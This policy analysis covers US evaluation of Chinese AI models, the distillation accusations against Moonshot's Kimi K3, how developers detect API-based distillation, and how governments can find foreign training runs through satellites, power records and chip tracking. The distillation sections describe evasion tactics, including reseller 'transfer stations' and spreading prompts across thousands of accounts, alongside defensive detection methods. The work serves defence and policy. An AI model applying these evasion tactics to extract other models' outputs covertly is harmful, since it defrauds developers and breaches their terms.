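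CAISI can download only what developers publish, and developers certainly have some stronger models for a time before publishing them. Zhipu withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Zhipu also let the public use GLM-5.3 Flash under the name Ox Alpha before acknowledging the model as its own. These delays were short. It is harder to determine whether any Chinese developer has a private model many months ahead of its public ones.

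Stamos and Perez both think this is possible, and they can cite reasons for secrecy. A model that is very good at finding software flaws would be valuable to China's security services, which would not want defenders to study it. MiniMax already withholds some of M4's capabilities from the public.

Chinese developers have financial reasons not to hide their best models. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, while the stock market valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026, roughly 600 times as much. A company in that position needs to convince investors that it can compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and hiding its best product for a year to help the state would be expensive. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models, so one that waits may lose customers to the others. Both DeepSeek and Zhipu also described their models as stronger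 than CAISI found them to be, which companies trying to conceal their strength would be unlikely to do. Limited access to chips also makes a large secret training run harder.

On this evidence, Chinese developers are likely to have private leads of weeks or a few months, but unlikely to have a general-purpose model far ahead of everything public. A specialised cyber model is harder to rule out, because GLM-5.3 suggests that a developer can add considerable hacking skill to an existing base model, which takes much less compute than training a new one. American companies also hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so even a strong private Chinese model would not necessarily mean that China was ahead.

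### Delays and politics at CAISI

CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, according to the Just Security article by a former State Department official. The Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. By the time the department published its evaluation on 30 September, DeepSeek had replaced R1 with newer models. The delay defeated much of the purpose of testing quickly, because officials trying to judge R1 in February could have used the results.

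Evaluations now appear sooner after a model's launch. CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release and its evaluation of GLM-5.2 after 31 days, though it had finished the GLM-5.2 work nine days before publishing (CAISI, 2026). The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared seven days after Moonshot launched the model and before the weights came out, so defenders had a warning while they could still prepare. Because they worked quickly, the institutes ran fewer tests and had to estimate Kimi K3's overall cyber score from a single benchmark.

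CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release. CAISI needed about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2, so a full report in three days is unrealistic, but a short report of cyber test results might be feasible. Chinese developers increasingly offer a model online before they publish its weights. CAISI could run a preliminary test with public questions during that interval and save its secret tests for the downloaded weights.

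By June 2026, administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe models, and asked that publication continue (Budd, 2026). Three weeks later CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, so any pause was short or did not cover Chinese models for long.

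The centre has also lost its leaders. Collin Burns was removed in April. His past at Anthropic is the usual explanation, but *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a Commerce official who said the department had simply decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing the formalities. MeriTalk reports that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

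In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna asked the reasons for these departures and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He pointed out that the AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate", a phrase that leaves the department room to withhold them. CAISI may still run the tests privately. The Kimi K3 assessment dealt only with cyber, but the GLM-5.2 report covered mathematics, software, biology and security at length, so its omission of censorship and propaganda looks like a choice, which CAISI did not explain.

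A reader could also suspect bias in the opposite direction. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology, and Lutnick greeted the first DeepSeek evaluation with the words "American AI dominates". The findings are more balanced than Lutnick's comments. CAISI reported that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. The UK AISI, which is not part of such a department, also found the Chinese models behind, though by somewhat less. Anyone who doubts the scores on the public benchmarks can download the same weights and repeat the tests, but they can't do this with PortBench because its questions have to stay secret to be useful.

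### What $60 million a year would buy

A Just Security article calls CAISI underfunded and estimates that $60 million a year could pay for a robust operation, including regular tests of Chinese models. The article does not break down that figure. The UK AISI estimates that one attempt by GLM-5.2 at the simulated company network costs about $46 at advertised prices, so ten attempts would cost less than $500. Even with many more tests, the computing bill for one model would be small compared with the salaries of the people who design the tests and investigate surprising results.

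CAISI could not test every model. The nine companies in a SemiAnalysis survey, reported by China Economic Review, released about 150 models a year on average. If CAISI tested only four important releases a year from each of the seven developers CNAS lists, it would have 28 models to assess. It published five evaluations in its first ten months of publishing them. Assessing 28 a year would require several teams working in parallel, and $60 million seems a plausible budget for them.

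The sum is also small compared with the cost of acting late, at just over 1% of the $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. But the House chairmen, who draw the same comparison, say the response to Huawei came much too late even though the warning came early. More tests would produce more warnings, but they would not make anyone act on them.

More money would not have released the R1 results any sooner either, since CAISI had finished the tests and was waiting for a decision. Congress could require CAISI, as a condition of the funding, to publish its unclassified findings within, say, 30 days of finishing a test, unless the secretary gave Congress a written reason for withholding them. The same rule could cover the censorship results. Commerce could still protect sensitive material, but it could no longer delay a report by failing to decide.

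## Kimi K3 and the evidence about how it was trained

Testing Kimi K3 can show how well it attacks a computer network, but not how Moonshot trained it. On 22 July 2026, six days after the model's launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had covertly distilled American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, on a large scale and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad.

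### The accusation and the replies

Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers were used to train K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

Kratsios's claim about chips was more specific, but the public case for it also rests on his post. He said Moonshot had used GB300 servers, which are among Nvidia's most powerful, both directly and through clusters in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House*), but Nvidia has an obvious interest in looser export rules.

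Whether anyone broke U.S. export rules depends on how Moonshot got the computing power. If it owned smuggled servers, someone did. If it rented time on servers that a company in Thailand had bought lawfully, a violation is less clear, because Congress is still considering whether to give the Commerce Department authority over remote access.

Moonshot does seem to have been short of chips for serving customers. It stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on 19 July because requests were approaching the limit of its computers, according to *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑* (林, 2026). But a company can have enough chips to train a model and still have too few to serve it when it suddenly becomes popular.

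Moonshot had denied distillation the day before Kratsios's post, in response to earlier rumours. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said K3's improvement came from original changes to the model's design. One of them is a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others. Standard attention compares every piece with every other, so a text ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. Huang said that with Moonshot's version, training on a text ten times as long costs only ten times as much.

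Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically to the post, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Xian was referring to the time between Fable 5's public release on 1 July and K3's launch on 15 July (other accounts say the 16th).

Xian's timeline leaves out 9 to 12 June, when Fable 5 was on sale before the Commerce Department's order shut it off. Moonshot could also have finished pre-training earlier and added Fable 5's answers during post-training, which can take days. About two and a half weeks of access was therefore enough to make some use of Fable 5, but probably too little for it to explain most of what K3 can do. Older Claude models, which had been available for much longer, could have contributed more.

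### How an American developer spots distillation

To distil a model through an API, a company has to ask it a great many questions and keep the answers. Leading American developers restrict access from China, so Chinese companies use resellers known as "transfer stations", which pass on requests and hide their origin, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

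The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that jump straight to maximum use, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy traffic for their price. A developer can also check whether many accounts behave like one customer. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek, which had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, as if a single program were dividing the work among them.

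The content of the requests can also suggest that someone is collecting training data. A person with a legal problem might ask a chatbot a dozen questions about it, whereas someone building a training set wants many answers of the same kind. The agencies found thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic also saw DeepSeek ask Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades to reward its own model for good answers during training.

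Working out who is behind the accounts is harder. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in linking each campaign to a particular Chinese lab. It compared internet addresses, the computers that sent the requests, and details attached to the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their services.

The government has no routine access to these logs. The NSA may intercept some of the traffic abroad, but only the American developer has an organized record of each account's prompts, the responses it received and how it paid. The government must either rely on the developer to share that record or demand it through legal process.

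Several companies published figures in 2026. Google's figures come from The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic's total comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI's figures come from Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

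| Source of the claim | Chinese companies named | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February | None in the figure given | Over 100,000 requests to Gemini in one campaign |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | About 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts; DeepSeek's part was over 150,000 exchanges |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, 8 September | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Zhipu | Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges |
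| OpenAI, 30 September | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" of the activity | 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July; 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July |

Anthropic's figures average nearly 700 exchanges per account, which a developer might notice from volume alone. OpenAI's average four prompts per user over two days. An account that sent four prompts would not stand out, so OpenAI could find the campaign only by seeing that thousands of users were making the same kind of request.

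The campaign OpenAI described was an attempt to extract its models' reasoning, which the company normally hides from users. It peaked more than a week after K3's launch, so most of it can't have helped the version Moonshot launched. OpenAI had noticed low-level activity from 1 July, but in late July its president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled its models. When OpenAI later named Moonshot, it gave no technical evidence and told Johnson it was withholding further details "for security reasons". A paper by eight outside researchers lends some support to the general suspicion. It suggests that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain American models' hidden reasoning, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*.

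### The September advisory

The 8 September advisory goes further than Kratsios's post. It says Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model" and used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models on the list of those Moonshot allegedly distilled.

The advisory doesn't give the amount of Fable 5 data or explain how the agencies know that Moonshot trained on it. They may have intelligence they can't publish. A reader has to take their word for it, and other parts of the document are careless.

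For example, the advisory says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had already published the original R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but both American models also came out after the period the advisory gives.

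Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Moonshot could have run the model on its own computers without a fraudulent account, and OpenAI would have had no record of that use. If the agencies know that Moonshot trained on the model's answers, they must have learned it some other way, perhaps from a cloud company or an intercepted message.

The advisory also says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this is an inference, and that the agencies present no direct evidence that Beijing directed or coordinated the campaigns.

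### What the logs leave out

An American developer's logs record the questions a customer sent and the answers it received, but not what the customer did with the answers. The customer may have trained on them, thrown most of them away, or used them only to compare its own model with a rival. According to the advisory, MiniMax's engineers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for ordinary software work. That may break Anthropic's terms, but it isn't distillation, and the two would look much the same in a simple count of requests.

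Even if Moonshot did train on the answers, no one can tell from the logs how much they helped. Distillation on the scale Anthropic disclosed could not replace pre-training. As a rough estimate, if each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's disclosure contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many.

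Post-training needs far less data, though. When DeepSeek released R1, it also fine-tuned small models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and reported large gains in mathematics and coding. By that standard, millions of well-chosen answers from Claude could improve a model considerably, and even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might help. Only Moonshot could measure the benefit, by repeating K3's post-training without the American data and comparing the two models.

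An American developer could look for signs that a Chinese model was trained on its answers. It could give suspected distillers answers with a harmless but distinctive habit, such as an unusual way of ordering the steps in a proof, and then look for that habit in the Chinese model's published weights. The advisory already recommends altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, though its aim is to make them less useful. Moonshot could defeat the test by rewriting the answers before training. Finding the habit would be much better evidence than anything the White House has published, but it would not show how much the answers helped.

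### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The three agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". Chan thinks it explains only part of their progress.

The public evidence fits Chan's view better. A model can learn how to behave from another model's answers, for example how to fix a program or plan a long task. The answers don't reveal that other model's design, so Moonshot could not have copied its more efficient attention from Claude's replies. A company also needs a strong pre-trained model before it can benefit much from a stronger model's answers. 林 writes that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked K3 as a threat to frontier developers' profits but thought that distillation could not account for its performance. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to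 steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios had similarly conceded in an April memo that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models.

Distillation still matters. Anthropic says the campaigns' main targets included coding and agentic work, which are among the most valuable things a model can do. Stopping distillation completely would probably slow Chinese models' improvement in those areas, but Chinese developers would still have their chips, researchers and own methods.

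China's commerce ministry answered the accusations on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said they "lack any actual evidence", cited the short interval between the American and Chinese releases, and accused Washington of a double standard on the grounds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also cited large multinationals that describe distillation as common in the industry. The denial would be more convincing without a defence of the practice, although a government can reasonably think both that an accusation is unproven and that the conduct would be normal anyway.

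The U.S. administration accepts part of the Chinese defence. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the administration treats small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development, but calls industrial-scale distillation theft when a company uses fraudulent accounts or breaches a developer's terms. Shen's article quotes posts by several AI experts saying that a model's output is not copyrighted. The stronger complaint against Moonshot is therefore about how it allegedly got access, and the logs are much better evidence of that than of what was used to train K3.

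### Sharing information among developers

A distiller can divide its requests among Claude, GPT and Gemini so that no single developer sees much of the campaign. The advisory therefore asks model developers, cloud companies and API resellers to compare what they see. SecureWorld objects that the advisory doesn't say who should organise this or what legal protection the companies would have.

OpenAI shared information about the July campaign with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading American developers founded in 2023. This helps other developers protect themselves, but it helps the government only if someone passes the information on.

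Antitrust law limits how far competitors can cooperate. They can usually warn each other about suspicious payment cards, internet addresses and patterns of questions, because such details reveal little about prices or business plans. Agreeing not to serve a particular customer would be riskier, because a court might treat it as a boycott. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies some antitrust protection when they exchanged information about cyber threats, but its definition of a threat excluded conduct that only violated consumer terms of service. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that exclusion covered a distiller who pays for an account and lies about who is using it.

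CAISI would be a sensible organiser, since it already has agreements with five of the developers and tests the Chinese models that might contain the stolen answers. It could combine the warning signs from each company and send back a list, and each developer would decide for itself whether to close an account. Congress could make the antitrust protection for these exchanges explicit. Before sharing anything, the companies would have to remove ordinary customers' conversations, which takes work and will sometimes go wrong.

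### Identity checks and sanctions

Developers could also require customers to prove who they are. Closing accounts achieves little at present. Just Security describes distillers replacing banned accounts within hours, and one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts. If each new account required a different real person or registered company, replacing thousands of them would take longer and cost more.

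But people who pass the check can sell their accounts. A congressional report quoted by ASIS International found Claude accounts and mirror sites openly on sale on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, where top listings showed 50,000 transactions. Checks would have to cover resellers as well as the first buyer, and resellers that make their money by hiding customers will not want to name them. Strict checks would also be a nuisance for students and small firms, so it would make more sense to require them only above a certain volume of use. Judging by OpenAI's figure of four prompts per user, though, a patient distiller could probably stay below almost any limit.

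Sanctions would punish Moonshot directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of Kratsios's post that the administration could impose them within weeks, The Next Web reports. Sanctions could frighten off Moonshot's foreign customers and investors. According to 林, the company's annualised revenue had passed $300 million by mid-June, its number of paying users abroad had grown by 400%, and it was reportedly preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong. The threat of sanctions might also deter other Chinese developers from distillation.

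Sanctions would not affect copies of K3 that people have already downloaded. The Chinese ministry has promised to take "all measures necessary" in response, and Moonshot might stop publishing its weights, which would leave CAISI with less to test. The government can often impose sanctions based on secret evidence, but the evidence it has published so far does not show that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5. Sanctions for that training would therefore be harder to defend than sanctions based on fraudulent accounts.

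### What Washington would stop seeing

A company that distills another developer's model also reveals information about itself. According to SecureWorld's summary of the advisory, MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This suggests that MiniMax was watching for releases and had prepared its systems in advance. DeepSeek asked Claude for versions of politically sensitive questions and answers that would be safe under Chinese censorship. From these requests and the grading requests, Anthropic learned something about how DeepSeek was training its next model, months before it could have from any technical report.

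If developers managed to cut off every Chinese account, they and the government would lose this source. More likely, the requests would move to resellers that hide their customers better, so the logs would still exist but nobody could tell which lab they concern. Chinese developers could also switch to running American open-weight models on their own machines, which would leave no logs in the United States.

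The advisory recommends giving suspected distillers worse answers, which lets the developer leave their accounts open and keep monitoring them. The developer has to do this without telling them, and some innocent customers will get worse answers too. If 1,000 accounts in a million belong to distillers, a detection system that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 950 distillers and nearly 10,000 innocent customers. The advisory also says that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they receive, so they may notice the change and stop using those accounts.

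Developers will still have to close some accounts, because every useful answer they let through may strengthen a competitor. Before they do, they could save the logs and give the government a summary of the requests, how they changed over time and how confident the developer is about who sent them. With several such summaries, CAISI could compare what a Chinese lab tried to extract with what its next model did well.

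## Finding data centres and training runs from outside

American companies can see the requests a Chinese developer sends to their models, but not its main training run, which takes place on computers the developer owns or rents. A foreign government can look for the building, electricity and chips used for that run without the developer's consent.

### The size of a frontier training run

Take a model trained with 10²⁶ operations on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run needs

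10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or a little over 96 days on 30,000 chips. At 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip, the cluster draws 39 megawatts (MW), about as much as 32,000 American households.

The real figure could be higher. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an Nvidia H100 and its share of the server use about 1 kW under heavy load, and that cooling adds 30% to 110%. On those assumptions, 30,000 chips need 39 to 63 MW.

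Few data centres are that large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, with 70% confidence. At an hour each, one analyst could examine even the higher number in about eight months. But the estimate is probably too low. It misses some centres that companies run for their own use and some in China, where the U.S. government most wants to look, and companies have built many more since 2023.

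### Satellite and thermal images

An ordinary satellite photograph shows a building's size, its electrical substation and its cooling equipment. The cooling equipment is the best clue, because almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it has rows of large cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

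This method works well for data centres of about 10 MW or more, which is enough power for 8,000 to 10,000 H100s. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, whose cooling equipment can look like that of a hospital or hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW limit rests on this one public study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

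Thermal images measure how warm a surface is, so they can help show whether a finished building is operating. The public ones are coarse. The thermal sensor on America's Landsat satellites takes one reading per square of about 100 metres by 100 metres, and the 2,000-square-metre building would fill only a fifth of it. Military and some commercial sensors are sharper, but weather and neighbouring factories can still make their readings hard to interpret.

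Satellites are most useful for early warning, because a large data centre usually takes a year or more to build. An analyst can see the foundations and the substation long before any training starts.

Even so, finding the buildings is slow. Epoch AI combined satellite images with building permits and company documents, and located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more.

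### Electricity records

A utility's meters measure consumption directly. Most businesses use much less power at night, but data centres use about the same amount around the clock, as do cold stores, some chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The U.S. Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, nearly twice the power of the 30,000-chip cluster.

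Meters can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, British Columbia's electricity company, searched for cannabis growers who were stealing power. It compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each growing site used 20 to 40 kW, about a thousandth of the power in the example.

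Beijing could do the same across China's grid, but Washington could get Chinese meter data only through espionage. It could more easily ask a friendly government in Southeast Asia for a particular site's records, though privacy law in some countries would limit what the utility could share.

### Sales, customs and supplier records

Sales records show how many chips a company bought, however small or large the order. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

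Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to specific companies, a far larger share than it could trace to specific buildings. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, about 5.5% of the total. If all were as fast as an H100, they would fill 37 clusters like the one in the example. But many must be serving customers, and no single Chinese developer owns them all.

Customs records list the declared contents, value and destination of each shipment. A sudden rise in server exports from Malaysia to Hong Kong would be worth investigating, but the customs category for servers also includes those without AI chips. The records are also wrong whenever a shipment is falsely declared.

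*The Closing Window* points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal record. Estimates of how many there are therefore vary widely. In 2025 CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At the low end, that would be enough chips for a third of the example cluster, while the middle estimate would be enough for nearly five clusters. Unless a government can narrow that range, it cannot tell whether smuggling is a minor source of computing power for Chinese labs or one of their main ones.

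Estimates of China's own production differ less. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which would put the 2025 figure nearer 300,000. Both estimates are now old and cover only one company. American officials can improve them by asking foreign memory makers what they have sold, since Huawei cannot finish more chips than it has memory for.

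### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement that advanced Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China.

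The admission is credible because Nvidia had strong reasons not to make it, but it does not narrow the estimates. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of diverting them to China. According to McGuire's (2026) analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Huang did not give a number.

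Megaspeed's case shows that complete sales records can still mislead. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of advanced AI chips to companies with Chinese headquarters anywhere in the world. Three weeks later Megaspeed passed to a newly formed Singaporean owner, and four days after that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash but went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, with billions in financing and Alibaba as its main customer. The sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was nominally Singaporean.

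Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire suggests that one of these suppliers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. U.S. rules allow sales of AI chips to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States, so a sale to Aivres would not have needed a licence either.

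Huang told the committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone" could stop it. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres. That would be slow but would produce better figures than any outside estimate.

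### Intercepted messages

Signals interception picks up what people write and say, such as a dealer's message about a delivery or an engineer's complaint about a failed run. A message about 2,000 chips is as easy to intercept as one about 100,000, so the size of the data centre hardly matters. But encryption may prevent an agency from reading the message, and the sender may be boasting or mistaken.

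The agency also has to know whose messages to intercept. It can get a name from a satellite image or a suspicious order, and the intercepted messages might then show what the chips are for. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the smallest site that interception could reveal, which would depend on classified capabilities and luck.

### What a building does not reveal

An analyst who found a 39 MW data centre in Inner Mongolia could not tell from above what its chips were doing. They could train one model with 10²⁶ operations in three months, but they could also run hundreds of small experiments, answer questions from a chatbot's customers, or recommend videos. Similarly, nobody could have told from the outside of High-Flyer's buildings that the hedge fund would give rise to a leading AI developer, DeepSeek.

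Parshall says detailed power readings can distinguish training from ordinary use of a model, because training makes a data centre's power draw rise and fall in a recognisable pattern. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a well-resourced government were trying to mislead the observer. The readings have to come from the local grid or the site itself.

A data centre may also have many tenants, so knowing who owns it doesn't reveal who is training there. Even an analyst who knew that Alibaba had started a large run on 1 March would not know what data it was using, whether the run would fail, or whether the finished model would be good at hacking. Officials would have to wait for the model itself, or find someone who had used it.

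Satellite images and chip counts give a rough upper limit on how much training a company can do. If a company's known sites draw 20 MW in total, it is probably not completing a 10²⁶-operation training run every three months, unless it rents computers elsewhere.

### Why power is becoming a weaker guide

The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 would have drawn about 2.7 MW, at 1.3 kW each. That is roughly a quarter of the power draw of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find, so better satellite coverage would probably not have warned Washington about V3, the model R1 was built on.

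Better algorithms also reduce the power needed to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a developer training for the same 96 days could match the 39 MW model with 13 MW after one year and a little over 4 MW after two. At the fastest rate, it would need less than 1 MW after one year.

Developers usually spend such savings on stronger models, so the largest clusters will probably keep growing and remain visible to satellites. The companies that satellites miss will be those behind the leaders, which can reproduce last year's dangerous capabilities with much less equipment. For a government worried about cyber attacks, one of these companies may matter more than the leader if it publishes its model's weights.

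Engineers are also getting better at training one model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart give this as a reason to track chips, since the size of any single building becomes a weaker guide to the size of the training run.

Later training weakens the link further, since an upgrade like GLM-5.3 involves no new pre-training run to detect. Users can also get better results from a reasoning model by letting it work for longer on each problem. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but *The Closing Window* notes that a cluster of a few chips can run it.

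### Rented computers and the November rule

Chinese developers can also train on chips that never enter China. At the Senate Banking Committee's December hearing, its chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The White House had accused Moonshot of this in July. Satellite images may well show such a data centre, but an analyst would probably count it as Malaysian or Thai capacity.

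*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres and exporters must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Data centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

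"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s:

| Cluster | Chips | Power at 1.3 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the November rule | About 760 H100s | 1 MW |
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 2,048 H800s | 2.7 MW |
| Smallest site that satellites reliably find | About 8,000 H100s | 10 MW |
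| 10²⁶ operations in 96 days | 30,000 H100s | 39 MW |

A cluster at the limit would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers clusters far smaller than those satellites can find, including one the size of DeepSeek's. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

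The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the U.S. and the exporter reports the transaction. The main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting the chips, but Commerce will also learn from the applications and reports who is buying chips in those five countries. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, would have had to apply for a licence.

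Commerce issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule regulates the chips themselves, so it does not depend on the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give Commerce power over remote use. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reported that the House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", so courts may have to decide whether data centres that served Chinese companies before November broke the law.

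Chinese companies can also buy some advanced chips legally. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of an approved chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. These sales give the U.S. government a reliable count of part of China's chip stock, but the government relies on the Chinese buyers to screen their own remote users, as the rule requires.

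### Reports from cloud providers

The government can learn about a customer from a licence application before the chips arrive, but not what the customer later does with them. A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and an official can use those two numbers to calculate the largest training run the customer could have done. If a provider reported that a Chinese customer had used 30,000 H100s continuously for 96 days, Commerce would know that the customer could have completed a 10²⁶-operation training run, even if the provider had never looked at the model.

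In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyber attacks. The new licences could include a similar requirement for foreign data centres that want American chips.

Customers would object that their computing use is a business secret. A drug company that suddenly rents 10,000 chips may not want any government to know. Commerce could reduce this problem by asking for reports only on Chinese-headquartered customers above the rule's limit, and by limiting those reports to the customer's owner, the number of chips and the dates. Even then, small providers would have to investigate complicated chains of ownership, which costs money and requires staff who can read foreign company registers.

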